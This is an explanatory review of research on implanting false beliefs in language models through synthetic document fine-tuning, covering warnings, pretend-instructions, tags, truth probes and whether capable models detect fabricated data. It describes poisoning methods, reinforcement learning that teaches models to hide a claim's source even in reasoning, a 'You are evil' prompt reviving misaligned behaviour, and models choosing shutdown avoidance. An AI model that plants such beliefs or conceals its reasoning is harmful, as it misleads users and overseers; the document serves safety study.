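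The variety of the training documents mainly affects how widely a model applies a false claim. In another experiment, the researchers always used 40,000 documents but varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. At the low end, the documents only reworded the basic description of the false world. Greater variety made little difference on direct questions but greatly improved the model's results on tests that required it to use the claim elsewhere.

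This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's result for biographies in a single fixed wording. It also means a researcher who asked only direct questions would miss most of the benefit of variety. A falsehood repeated word for word might change little beyond the model's answer to a direct question, while the same falsehood in news reports, manuals and recipes could also affect how the model reasons about other questions.

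The format of the training text matters less. Invented conversations between a user and an assistant worked as well as documents, as long as the model trained on both sides. Plain explanatory text worked less well than documents, even at the same total length. SDF usually trains a small set of weights added to the model, but an even smaller set can work. When Slocum and colleagues reduced it to the smallest size the technique allows, one pass through the documents was much less effective, but ten passes restored strong belief.

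The experiments with edited documents showed that consistency and directness matter. A claim's prior plausibility also predicts much of the variation in belief rate after training. Before training, the researchers gave the model two-option questions about each claim and recorded the log probability of the false option. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating this number to the belief rate after training, with one point for each of the 24 claims. On most tests, prior plausibility accounted for roughly 60% of the variation between claims (r² near 0.6). The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were weaker predictors.

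Training doesn't explain all of this relationship. If the model already leaned towards a false claim, as it did with many claims about events after its cutoff, it would have a high belief rate after training even if the documents had no effect. A better test of how plausibility affects learning would be whether it predicts the *change* in belief. The figure of 0.6 may also not hold for other falsehoods, because it comes from only 24 claims in four deliberately different classes.

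The challenges still show a clear general pattern, in which egregious claims held up worst and subtle ones usually survived. An ordinary hoax or a convincing error is more like the claim about Roman concrete than the one about gravity. It contradicts little that the model has learned well, so the model has less basis for rejecting it.

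## Whether warnings, labels and prompts keep false material apart

If a model has little basis of its own for rejecting a plausible falsehood, the surrounding text might provide one, as fact-checkers' notes do for human readers. Researchers have tried three ways of doing this with language models, which differ in what the model learns to predict and in what remains in its input during testing.

| Device | What comes before the false text in training | What the model learns to predict | What is present in the test |
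|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | A statement that the text is false | The document or conversation | No warning |
| Instruction | An account of the false claim and an order to pretend that it is true | The document or conversation | No instruction |
| Claim in the prompt | The claim itself, inside a tag | The document, but not the tag | A tag with a claim in it, or no tag |

### Warnings at the top of a document

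Slocum and colleagues added a warning to the top of every synthetic document in a training set. The basic version called the text "a synthetic document inserted into LLM training data to make them believe something false". A longer version also summarised the implanted claim and identified its false parts. Another, meant to be harder to overlook, described the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

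The warnings lowered belief in egregious claims, such as the inverse cube law. On average, they had "little to no impact" on belief in more plausible claims, such as the one about Roman concrete.

When the researchers asked the models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimer and recognised that the documents were false. Slocum and colleagues suggest that a model either does not use this ability during training, or recognises the falsehood and absorbs the claim anyway, but their results do not show which.

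Training did little to make the models use the warnings. Every document about the claim carried one, and little else in the training set mentioned the subject, so learning to repeat the claim only in documents with warnings would not have lowered the training loss.

The size of the training set may also have hidden a partial effect of the warnings, because the standard set is much larger than necessary to teach a model plausible claims. If a warning halved the effect of each document, 40,000 documents with warnings would still have as much effect as 20,000 without them. A test with a few thousand documents would be more sensitive.

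The researchers also put warnings in invented conversations, at the start of either the user's message or the assistant's reply. Again, the warnings reduced belief only in egregious claims. Warnings in the user's message worked slightly better.

### Falsehoods paired with corrections

Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect from labels in *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*. They collected 1,611 claims about politics, health and science that fact-checkers had found to be false, marked each one as false and paired it with a correction. They mixed these with 30,609 accurate question-and-answer pairs, so the false claims made up 5% of the examples, and fine-tuned four open models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the models rejected an average of 76.0% of 200 false claims that were not in the training set, up from 45.8%.

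The text after the label probably explains much of the difference. In the documents with warnings, the warning came before about 500 tokens of text that treated the claim as true, and a model lowered its loss by predicting that text. In the experiment by Raza and colleagues, a model lowered its loss by predicting the correction. A hoax article with a one-line editor's note is more like the documents with warnings, and an article debunking the hoax is more like Raza and colleagues' training text.

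The models also rejected false claims they hadn't trained on. After training only on health claims, they rejected 84.2% of other false health claims, 68.5% of those about science and 61.8% of those about politics. But the test contained only false claims, so a model that rejected everything would also have scored well. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, fell by only half a point on average, but a multiple-choice exam gives a model little opportunity to reject a true statement. Raza and colleagues list excessive refusal among the problems that still need study. The rejection rates also don't show whether the models could recall the false claims they had trained on.

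### Instructions to pretend

Slocum and colleagues had much more success with an instruction to pretend. They trained a model on invented conversations in which the system prompt gave the full false account, called it false, and said that the model "must pretend as if these facts are true". When they then tested the model without the system prompt, it did not accept any class of the false claims.

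They also tried putting a similar instruction at the top of documents. These two versions worked better than their other ways of signaling that the material was false.

| | Documents | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Warning that the material is false | Lowers belief in egregious claims only | Lowers belief in egregious claims only |
| Instruction to pretend it is true | Prevents belief in egregious claims and substantially lowers belief on one harder test | Prevents belief in claims of every class |

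The harder test shows the model full accounts of the true and false versions and asks which is more likely.

In the table, the full protective effect required an instruction to pretend, given in a conversation. Calling the material false was not enough, and neither was the conversation format alone, because conversations with a warning still implanted plausible claims.

Slocum and colleagues suggest that the instruction puts the model into a role, and that training changes how the model plays that role but not its ordinary, truthful answers. A simpler explanation is that the system prompt already contained the answers. A model that can copy 450°F from its instructions can predict the assistant's replies well without storing the temperature in its parameters, so training would change the parameters less.

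The instruction at the top of the documents also summarised the false account but worked less well, so copying cannot be the whole explanation. An assistant model has been trained extensively to follow system prompts in conversations, and probably much less to follow instructions at the top of an article, so it may have treated the document version as just more text to predict.

If the model learned the claim as part of a role, it retained the claim without accepting it as fact, but if it only copied the claim from the prompt, it may not have retained it. The tests without the system prompt cannot distinguish these outcomes. Restoring the original prompt would not help, because the model could copy the claim from it. A better test would tell the model to pretend again, without saying what to pretend, and then ask it how hot an oven should be for a cake.

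### What similar prompts can bring back

Studies of behaviour suggest that models can retain behaviour learned under a special training prompt, even if they rarely show it without that prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on code with security flaws, which can make a model behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. During training, the system prompt told the model that it was a malicious, evil assistant. Without that prompt, the trained models very rarely behaved maliciously, so ordinary tests would have missed what they had learned. But the prompt "You are evil" easily brought the behaviour back, and prompts about writing code also brought some of it back.

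Such behaviour can also appear outside the setting it was meant for. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a similar method that uses an invented token to mark a "quarantine" setting. Misaligned behaviour often returned even when the prompt negated the quarantine statement, although the size of this effect varied widely between training runs. If factual claims work the same way, a model that had learned to confine a story to texts labelled as hoaxes might repeat it to a user who wrote "this is not a hoax". This is speculative because the results concern how a model behaves, not what it accepts as true.

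### A tag that limits when a claim comes up

The fixed tag that Slocum and colleagues used in their main experiments has the narrower purpose of keeping a model from bringing up an implanted claim where it isn't relevant. SDF makes a claim prominent as well as believable. For example, a model trained to believe that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and unanimous support from a US advisory committee could bring up the drug when a user asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy. Nearly all the synthetic documents are about one subject, so a model can lower its loss by expecting that subject everywhere.

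The tag, a prefix called DOCTAG, reduces this. The loss excludes the prefix, so the model learns what follows it without learning to write it. Since the ordinary web pages in the training set have no prefix, the model can learn to expect the subject only after DOCTAG.

Removing the web pages made stray mentions more common. Including the prefix in the loss made models accept the claims less, especially when they answered questions about causal implications or compared full accounts of both versions. The researchers also tried alternatives, such as leaving the first third of each document out of the loss, and some of these also weakened acceptance.

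The DOCTAG prefix mainly limits when a model mentions a claim, and does much less to stop the model from accepting it. Slocum and colleagues measured their high belief rates using questions without the prefix.

The prefix may still have some effect on whether a model uses a claim. In *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, Højmark and Scheurer (2026) describe work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Their models could recall implanted information when asked directly, but often did not use it when tests called for it less directly. They stopped using the prefix and report that dropping it "seems to make the knowledge more unconditionally available". This is a practical impression rather than a controlled comparison, but it fits the earlier finding that tagged documents were less effective at teaching a model new behaviours.

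Højmark and Scheurer improved recall most by placing the prompts from their tests at the start of the training documents, which tied the information to those prompts. The method did not work for every model, and some models became much worse as chat assistants.

### Stating the claim before the document

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes a model that accepts claims from a tag, trained with a method called prompt-conditioned SDF. One training example begins with a tag stating that the Juno spacecraft found in December 2026 that Jupiter's Great Red Spot had disappeared. An article titled "Goodbye to the Great Red Spot" follows, and the loss is computed only on the article. The main model was trained on nearly 500,000 documents covering 1,025 claims.

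The researchers want the model to accept whatever the tag contains, which is the opposite of a warning's purpose. But they also want it to behave normally without the tag, and their search for suitable training settings tested how well the false material stayed separate.

The experiment used three learning rates, which set the size of each training step: 0.00006, 0.00012 and 0.00024. With a false claim in the tag, belief was the same at all three rates after 64 steps. With no tag, belief stayed at the untrained model's level at the lowest rate but rose at both higher rates.

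The result at the lowest rate is evidence that the model kept the false material separate. It gave false answers with the tag and its original answers without it, although it had trained on many documents that presented falsehoods as true. If training had simply replaced the original information, the falsehoods should have appeared with or without the tag. The main model also remained better than ordinary SDF models at telling real names from newly invented ones, with a separation of 0.842 compared with 0.620.

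However, doubling the learning rate was enough to eliminate the separation, and testing the model only with the tag would not have revealed the change. One conjecture is that every document trains the model to rely on the tag, so even small updates add up to strong reliance, while only the documents about a particular claim train the model to store that claim. Larger updates may therefore be needed before the claim affects answers without the tag.

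The mixture of training data also matters. When the researchers trained on documents alone, belief without the tag was 56% even at the lowest learning rate, and 67% and 77% at the higher rates. They therefore added chat examples, which made up 5.6% of the main training set. Many of these paired the original model's answers with ordinary requests that had no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant claim. Such examples penalise a model for changing its answers when there is no relevant tag. The web pages that Slocum and colleagues used do this less directly, because they are not answers to user questions.

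The learning-rate result does not show that the model stored the claims, because the tag puts the claim in the prompt, and the model can repeat it without remembering any of the documents. A stricter test would put the claim about the Great Red Spot in the tag and ask for a detail found only in the documents, such as the exact day of the discovery. If the model could give the date only when the tag was present, it would have stored the material but kept it separate. Never being able to give the date might mean that it had learned to accept what the tag states without retaining the rest of the material.

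### A general habit of trusting the tag

Results on new claims suggest that much of what the model learned was such a habit. Belief in these claims rose from 9% to 86%, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training claims.

Adding more documents about each claim helped much less than adding more claims. In a separate experiment with 40 claims, models acted on new claims without citing the prompt in 28% of answers after training on 100 documents per claim, and in 32% after training on 500. The models seem to have learned a general rule from the variety of claims.

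The rule did not transfer perfectly. The same language model had written both the training claims and the claims in the main tests. When tested on false claims from two public datasets, the trained model believed them without citing the prompt about 16% of the time after training on 100 claims and about 60% after 4,000. For the researchers' own new claims, the figures were about 54% and 76%.

The largest model in the study, Qwen3.6-27B, was also more likely to say where a claim came from. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 claims, it acted on the claim in the tag about 90% of the time, but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Citing the prompt counts as a failure under the study's scoring rule, but it is a better result for keeping false material apart, because a user who is told the source of a claim has a chance to doubt it.

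The researchers got smaller models to cite the tag or system prompt less often by training them with reinforcement learning. They rewarded a model only when it acted on the claim and never named either one, even in its reasoning. They acknowledge that this could teach a model to hide the source without making it believe the claim any more than before. Partly for this reason, they also examined the model's internal activity with a method called the Jacobian lens.

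Some test questions make belief look stronger than it is. In one published example, the tag contained the claim that Mark Zuckerberg invented Python in 2015, and the question was how many years after Facebook's founding this happened, "based on this account". The model's reasoning mentioned this wording, and it answered 11 years. The judge counted the answer as belief, although someone who thought the claim absurd could have answered the same way.

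Challenges are more informative because the model must maintain the claim against an objection. In a test with 80 claims, a user told the model that reliable sources disagreed, then that authoritative references stated the opposite. The original Qwen3-8B still asserted the claim in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% after prompt-conditioned SDF and 55% after reinforcement learning. In the main set of challenges, where ordinary SDF did better, the tag was least effective for egregious claims and for events after the model's knowledge cutoff.

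## How false and fictional claims are represented inside the model

A model that has learned never to name the source of a claim can seem to believe the claim when it is only answering as if the claim were true. Researchers look for this difference in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer of the network computes as it processes text. If a model stored a hoax as false, or a novel as fiction, its activations might reflect this even if its answers did not.

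### How a truth probe works

To train a truth probe, researchers run a model on statements that they know to be true or false. They record the activations at one layer, often at the last token, when the model has read the whole statement. This gives a list of several thousand numbers, h, for each statement, and the probe converts the list into a probability:

p(true) = σ(w · h + b)

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, b is a constant, and w is a direction in the space of activations. Logistic regression, a common method, adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the known answers. The simpler mass-mean probe subtracts one average from another:

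w = mean(h for true statements) − mean(h for false statements)

A probe should also work on subjects outside its training set, because otherwise it may have learned something about its training statements other than their truth. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, a forum post about experiments on small Llama models, reports that a mass-mean probe trained on statements about Spanish vocabulary averaged 93.5% accuracy on statements about the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers.

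A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information that separates true from false statements, but not that the model uses this information. Some evidence suggests that models do use it. Marks and colleagues, whose work the post summarises, shifted a model's activations along a probe's direction and found that the model's judgements of truth changed.

A failed probe, such as the one that found no source tags in the experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, is harder to interpret. The information may be missing, or the model may store it in another layer or in a form the probe cannot read.

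A probe trained only on ordinary facts shows whether an implanted claim resembles ordinary truths inside the model. Adding implanted claims to the probe's training set makes it possible to test whether anything distinguishes the false ones.

### Standard probes on implanted claims

Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probes on ordinary facts, using 200 true and false answers to questions about which category something belongs to, such as whether a Colombian airline is a company or an artist. They took the activations from layer 35 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

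They then applied the probes to two-option questions about each implanted claim, such as whether gravity follows an inverse square or an inverse cube law. Adding each option to the question gave one true and one false statement. The researchers counted a pair as showing belief only if the probe classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false.

By this measure, belief rates were high after synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) for all but the most egregious claims. The model's representation of the original fact had therefore also come to resemble that of a falsehood.

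Prompted models also had high belief rates on this test, although they often abandoned the same claims when challenged. A standard probe may therefore detect which answer counts as correct in the current conversation, regardless of what the model has stored. Consistent with this explanation, the probe's belief rates fell more for prompted models than for SDF models when the researchers added the warning that the model had just been trained on something false.

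Belief rates were lower when the statements were written as ordinary chat replies. But the probes also misclassified many of these replies in the original model, so the rates may have been lower simply because the probes worked less well on that format.

### Probes trained to find implanted falsehoods

For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model. They also collected, but did not implant, facts on 20 other subjects. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects to separate true from false statements, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each subject.

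The true implanted claims are a control. Without them, the probe could appear to detect false claims when it was only detecting claims from synthetic documents.

These adversarial probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but failed on all the claims about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and on three of the five claims about events before it.

The failure on events after the cutoff is unsurprising, because the model had never learned what really happened and so had no stored fact for the claim to contradict. The results for the three earlier events are stronger evidence of acceptance. The model's original training text probably contained accurate reports of those events, yet a probe trained to find implanted falsehoods still classified the false claims about them as true.

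The probes detected the subtle claims, including the one about Roman concrete. The larger SDF models usually defended such claims when challenged. A model may therefore use a claim as fact in its answers while its activations still differ from those for genuine knowledge. The comparison is imperfect because the behavioural tests used a 70-billion-parameter model with one claim at a time, while the probes used an 8-billion-parameter model with 40 claims.

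Such a difference would be useful because a model needs some internal distinction to keep a claim separate from what it accepts as fact. The distinction must also reflect the right property, such as the claim being false. It might not help if it reflects only that the claim came from an oddly written document.

### What sets the false claims apart

To find out what an adversarial probe was detecting, Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature has its own direction, d, so the researchers could measure how closely it matched the probe's direction, w:

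score = w · d

Features with positive scores push the probe towards "true", and those with negative scores push it towards "false". The researchers examined the 20 features with the largest scores, positive or negative, and published these six examples.

| What the feature responds to | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| False geography and history | Toronto is the capital of Canada | −0.36 |
| Normal or typical things | Telling normal records from outliers in a dataset | +0.34 |
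| Labels such as "true" and "false" | Answers to true-or-false questions | +0.33 |
| Cautious or traditional choices | A character who sticks to what he knows | +0.31 |
| Conspiracy theories | Nuclear bombs do not exist | −0.29 |
| Hypothetical scenarios | A baseball pitched at 90% of the speed of light | −0.26 |

The features for false geography and conspiracy theories are the best evidence of disbelief, because they suggest that the model represents some implanted claims the way it represents other falsehoods. The feature for hypothetical scenarios suggests something closer to compartmentalization, since a model that stored the cube law of gravity as a hypothetical could reason about it without accepting it.

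The features for normal things and cautious choices probably reflect the surprised tone of the synthetic documents. Models also often mentioned an implanted claim when the researchers asked them whether they held any surprising beliefs. Documents about a real but surprising discovery could have the same effect, so Slocum and colleagues warn against treating a successful probe as proof that the model disbelieves a claim.

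The scores also describe the probe, not the claims. A score of −0.26 means the feature for hypothetical scenarios partly matches the probe's direction, but it does not show how strongly the cube law activates that feature. A more direct test would measure the feature's activity on each implanted claim before and after training. Researchers could also suppress the feature and see whether the model becomes more likely to use the claim.

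### Traces of when a model learned something

A model's activations may also reflect when in training it learned a piece of information. Slocum and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Krasheninnikov and colleagues on this effect, and they implanted true claims as well as false ones partly to control for it. The model learned both kinds in the same late stage of training, so a probe could not separate them just by detecting recently learned material.

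When Slocum and colleagues removed the true implanted claims from the probe's training set, the probe identified false claims about events before the cutoff more easily. It still failed on all the claims about events after the cutoff and largely failed on two of the claims about earlier events. The improvement suggests that synthetic document finetuning (SDF) leaves a detectable trace unrelated to truth. That trace could come from the documents' style, their late position in training, or both.

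A model could in principle use a record of training order to keep false documents apart from other material. If it learned a set of false documents last, and its activations marked everything from that stage, it could treat all of that material as less reliable. But the mark would also cover anything true from that stage. It would be little help with hoaxes in pretraining, where false stories, accurate reports and corrections are mixed together throughout. Even if a probe could read the mark, that would not show that the model uses it.

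### Whether words such as "false" surface

A truth probe needs examples of statements labelled true or false, and its result depends on which examples the researchers choose. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* uses the Jacobian lens, which needs no such examples. The lens translates the activations in a middle layer into the words they would make the model more likely to produce.

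For each layer l, the researchers fit a matrix J that approximates how a change in that layer's activations, h, would affect the final layer. They then apply the model's own output step:

token scores = U · norm(J h)

Here norm rescales the activations as the model does before producing a word, and U converts the result into a score for every token. The researchers count how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens are on a list of words for falsity and confusion, such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The list has 15 English and 35 Chinese words, because the lens produces words in both languages for Qwen3-8B. The researchers expect such words to appear more often in the top ten when a model repeats something it takes to be false.

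The table gives the count when the model has just finished reading a statement in the prompt tag, averaged over layers 16 to 28 of the model's 36.

| Model | Statement in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on one false claim | The claim it trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF on one false claim | Claims used to train other SDF models | 0.324 |
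| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False, and not in its training set | 0.013 |

Training a model on a false claim lowered the count for that claim to the level of a true statement. The effect was largely specific to that claim, as the count for other falsehoods remained much higher. This is good evidence against the idea that an SDF model always represents its implanted claim as false but answers as if it were true. However, the lens would miss any representation that doesn't point towards words on the list.

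The prompt-conditioned model is harder to interpret. It had never trained on the false claims in this test, yet its count for them was almost the same as for true statements. It may have accepted the claims or learned not to check anything in the tag.

Another test gives some support to the second explanation. The researchers put simple false statements in the system prompt, with and without the tag, and counted signs of falsity inside the model. The original model had a count of 1.46 with the tag and 1.74 without it. The trained models, including the one with added reinforcement learning, had counts of at most 0.01 with the tag and 0.31 to 0.34 without it. Training greatly reduced the signs of falsity even for statements outside the tag. A model that had stopped checking its system prompt could produce the same result as one that believed it.

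The researchers had fitted the lens to the original model, so a low count could also mean that the lens no longer suited the trained model. This is unlikely, because they got nearly the same results when they fitted a new lens to each trained model.

The researchers compared each claim's count with how often the model maintained it, using the 80 claims from the earlier test with two objections, and the results were mixed. The model trained with reinforcement learning maintained claims with higher counts less often (a rank correlation of −0.37). For the model trained without it, the correlation was close to zero (0.03). The lens distinguishes the original model from the trained ones, but it does not yet reliably predict which claims a trained model will defend.

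### Whether false training blurs truth in general

In the lens results, SDF models had a count of 0.324 for other models' false claims, compared with the original model's 0.534 for false claims. This may mean that training on one falsehood slightly weakens a model's response to others. The forum post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* tests this more directly.

The researcher trained Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters on documents about one of three false claims. Before and after training, a truth probe assigned each of 40 simple statements a probability of being true. The statements included "The Great Wall of China is in China" and "Shakespeare wrote The Hunger Games". The table gives the average probability for true statements minus the average for false ones. A value of 1 would mean perfect separation.

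| Training material | 3B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| False: how to bake a cake | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| False: a new dwarf planet | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| False: arithmetic depends on location | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Control: conversations about booking trips | Not tested | 0.88 |
| Control: conversations with a helpful assistant | Not tested | 0.89 |
| Control: maths problems | Not tested | 0.75 |

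All three false claims reduced the separation between true and false statements in both models, although the statements had nothing to do with cakes or planets. In the 8B model, the probability for true statements fell from 0.90 to between 0.70 and 0.83, while the probability for false statements stayed near zero. In the 3B model, the probability for true statements hardly changed, but the probability for false ones rose from 0.08 to between 0.14 and 0.18.

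The reduction persisted when the researcher trained a new probe after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents truth, which would make an old probe less accurate even if the model still separated true from false just as well. The new probes make rotation an unlikely explanation for the whole effect.

The controls leave it uncertain why the separation shrank. Training on the two sets of conversations barely changed it, which is consistent with the post's conclusion that false content is the cause. But training on the maths problems reduced it by 0.13, about as much as the false documents did on average, so the cause might instead be long training on unusual material, true or false. The conversations also differ from the synthetic documents in format, so they are not a close match. Synthetic documents about true claims, written in the same style, would be a better control.

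The table is based on only 40 statements and has no error margins, so small differences in it are weak evidence. But the result broadly agrees with the reality drift described in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, where training on unrelated synthetic documents made models more likely to treat fictional names as real.

The post also tested whether a false claim affects how a model represents related statements. For the cake claim, the 3B model's probability for the claim rose from 0.27 to 0.80, and its average probability for 20 related statements rose by 0.27. In the 8B model, the probability for the claim rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but the average for the related statements fell by 0.02. For the claim about arithmetic, the change spread to related statements in both models.

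The cake result could mean that the 8B model kept the claim separate. It could also mean that the claim was too weakly implanted to affect anything else, since the probe's average for it was still just below one half. The 70-billion-parameter models that Slocum and colleagues trained did apply implanted claims to related questions, so the isolation in the 8B model may not carry over to larger models.

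### Familiar fiction and unfamiliar inventions

A model may have learned both a novel's story and that it is fiction, unlike with an implanted claim. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared familiar fiction with made-up material that models were unlikely to have seen, using 21 open models with about 3 to 73 billion parameters.

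They used statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the meanings of words. Each subject had four main kinds of statement:

| Kind | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|
| True | Surat is in India | An existing dataset |
| False | Palembang is in the Dominican Republic | The same dataset |
| Familiar fiction | Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean | Lists of invented places, drugs and words |
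| Unfamiliar invention | Norminsk is in Jamoates | A random name generator |

The researchers invented one set of names to match the letter-pair frequencies of the words in the true and false statements, and another to match those of the words in the fiction. This reduced the chance that spelling differences would explain the results. The researchers also used database checks and web searches to exclude names that really existed.

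The exact training data for these models is not public, so Dies and colleagues estimated how familiar a statement was from the probability that a model assigned to its key words. True statements scored highest on average, followed by false statements, fictional statements and random inventions. Fictional statements that are correct within their own story scored higher than the fictional set as a whole, which fits the idea that models retain some of the content of fiction and not just its names.

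The researchers measured stability by temporarily counting one group of invented statements as true, then checking whether the model still accepted real truths. They call an accepted truth that the model then rejects a retraction:

retraction rate = accepted truths that the model later rejects / all truths that it accepted at first

In the behavioural test, the prompt began with 100 statements from one group, followed by a question about whether a real fact was true, false or neither. The test of representations used a probe trained to separate true statements from everything else, then trained again with one group of inventions labelled as true.

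The table gives the median retraction rates in the behavioural test for two of the subjects.

| Statements placed in the prompt | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions spelled like real words | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Inventions spelled like fictional words | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Familiar fiction | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Familiar fiction that is correct within its story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

A hundred unfamiliar made-up items caused a typical model to reject about half or more of the truths it had accepted, while familiar fiction had a much smaller effect. The difference was less clear for medicines, possibly because many of the fictional drugs and diseases came from obscure lists and may have been little more familiar to the models than the random made-up items.

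These rates may exaggerate how much the models' beliefs changed. After reading 100 nonsensical statements, a model may become more inclined to answer "neither" to everything. Models also often accepted fewer of the truths they had initially rejected after reading inventions than after reading fiction. A general shift away from answering "true" would explain both results without any change in what the models had stored about cities or words.

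The probes' retraction rates stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. Relabelling fiction as true therefore had little effect on which real facts the probes classified as true. Inventions often caused more retractions than fiction, but the differences were small, and which of the two caused more varied by subject.

The study is therefore good evidence that models respond differently to familiar fiction and unfamiliar inventions in a prompt, but weak evidence that they store the two differently. A more direct test would train one probe to separate fiction from fact, and another to separate statements that are correct within a story from those that are not. If both worked on stories outside their training sets, the model's activations would contain the story's content and its status as fiction, both of which compartmenting requires.

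## Whether more capable models would recognise and reject fabricated material

Most of the models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of 2026. A more capable model might detect that a set of documents is fabricated and therefore not learn from it. This matters to developers who deliberately train models on invented documents, and one critic has argued that the practice could go wrong.

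Adding machine-written documents about AI systems to pretraining text is a recent practice. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The AI systems behaved well in high-stakes situations in some documents and badly in others. The researchers then gave the models 2,671 matching scenarios, each with a choice between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as avoiding shutdown. A model trained without the extra documents chose the harmful action 45% of the time. Training on documents about well-behaved systems reduced this to 9%, and training on documents about badly behaved ones raised it to 51%.

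The post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* (June 2026) warns that training on fabricated documents may stop working in models with high situational awareness, meaning knowledge of their own circumstances, such as how they were trained. Its author labels the argument speculative. Such models might recognise the fabrications because the documents are machine-written, nothing else in the training text refers to them, and language models are good at inferring where a text came from. The author cites the source-tag experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues as evidence that models can learn to take less from low-quality documents. A model that spotted the fabrications might also conclude that its developers had tried to mislead it, and adopt the character of a child rebelling against parents who hid the outside world.

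That last step is about a model's character. The part of the argument that concerns belief has three premises:

1. A capable model can tell fabricated documents from real ones.
2. It can connect this recognition with what it learned from the documents.
3. It will then give what it learned less weight.

### Telling fabricated documents from real ones

Current models can already recognise fabricated material to a large extent. Slocum and colleagues asked the original Llama 3.3 70B to rate 40 of their synthetic documents on how machine-generated they looked. For most of the implanted claims, it rated the documents as highly synthetic, often nearly as synthetic as documents that opened with a warning saying so. Yet the same model changed its answers after training on such documents.

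However, a machine-written document can be accurate, and Slocum and colleagues used the same method to implant true claims as well as false ones. A model that rejected everything synthetic would reject both. One commenter on the post also doubts that a model would expect its training data to look any particular way, since developers choose data based on availability, quality and their computing power. The post's author replies that models will care about what is real, and will therefore treat synthetic exercises that teach a skill differently from documents that claim to describe the world.

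A stronger model may notice signs that a weaker one misses. The revision step in synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is partly meant to remove signs of machine writing, such as unfilled placeholders. Claude 4 Sonnet nevertheless rated the revised documents as *more* synthetic than the drafts, while the original Llama's ratings barely changed. One round of revision also increased Llama's acceptance of the claims, so the most natural-looking documents are not necessarily the most effective at instilling them. The researchers did not train Claude on the documents, so its ratings support the first premise but do not test the other two.

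### Connecting the documents with the claims

Slocum and colleagues offer two explanations for Llama's behaviour. Llama may not assess how realistic a document is while training on it, in which case the second premise fails, or it may do so with little effect on what it learns, in which case the third fails. The ratings cannot show which explanation is right, because the researchers got them by asking Llama, and training does not include a request to judge a document before learning from it.

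The commenter who doubted that models have expectations about their data also argues that models would recognise fabricated documents too late. To reject a document while training on it, a model would need situational awareness during pretraining or soon afterwards, which the commenter does not expect by default even in much more capable models. Otherwise, the model would have to recall the documents later in rich detail and reason about them. The commenter finds this plausible, but adds that by then the model would probably have trained on many other synthetic documents and would have no reason to single these out.

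The post's author agrees that a base model has no situational awareness, but suggests that synthetic and real documents might leave different internal representations during pretraining. Once the assistant's personality emerges in later training, it might use that difference to reason about how its developers made it.

Some evidence counts against this. The model in the source-tag experiment had apparently kept no record of the source that it could use later. Training also weakened models' ability to recognise fabricated documents. SDF models rated documents about their own implanted claim as more realistic than the original Llama did. For some of the more plausible claims, including the one about the Kansas vote, they rated the documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. An article reporting that the Kansas amendment passed looks wrong only to a reader who knows that it failed,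 so a model that has accepted the claim has lost one of its best reasons for suspecting the documents.

When the researchers told SDF models that they had recently been trained on something false, the models struggled to identify it in a single reply. They did better over a four-turn conversation with a second model, which did not know the subject but was instructed to help them work it out. This shows that, with help, a model can find the claim its training emphasised, but it does not show that the model can tell the claim is false.

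Slocum and colleagues raise the possibility that a sufficiently intelligent model aware of synthetic document finetuning (SDF) might use quirks of the documents, such as their surprised tone, to infer that the associated claims were false. This would be a problem for anyone relying on SDF. The model would have to identify the false claims itself, as the researchers' probes did from outside.

### Whether recognition leads to discounting

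Another commenter, whom the post's author addresses as one of the researchers behind alignment pretraining, replies that the evidence from Krasheninnikov and colleagues is slightly out of date, citing a later finding by Slocum and colleagues that the credibility of the sources in synthetic documents made little difference. This is only a partial answer, because that experiment did not include disreputable sources.

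A test of what happens when a model knows about SDF is more relevant. Slocum and colleagues took Anthropic's blog post describing the method, removed references to their test claims, and used it in two ways:

- They trained a model on 40,000 paraphrases of the post and then on the synthetic documents. This imitates a future model that has read about SDF in pretraining.
- They put the post in the system prompt of models that had already been through SDF, so that the description was in front of the model as it answered.

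Neither version reduced the model's belief in the implanted claims. The first is more realistic, and the second reminds the model more directly. Both gave the model only general information about the technique, so it would still have had to work out that the technique had been used on it, and for which claim.

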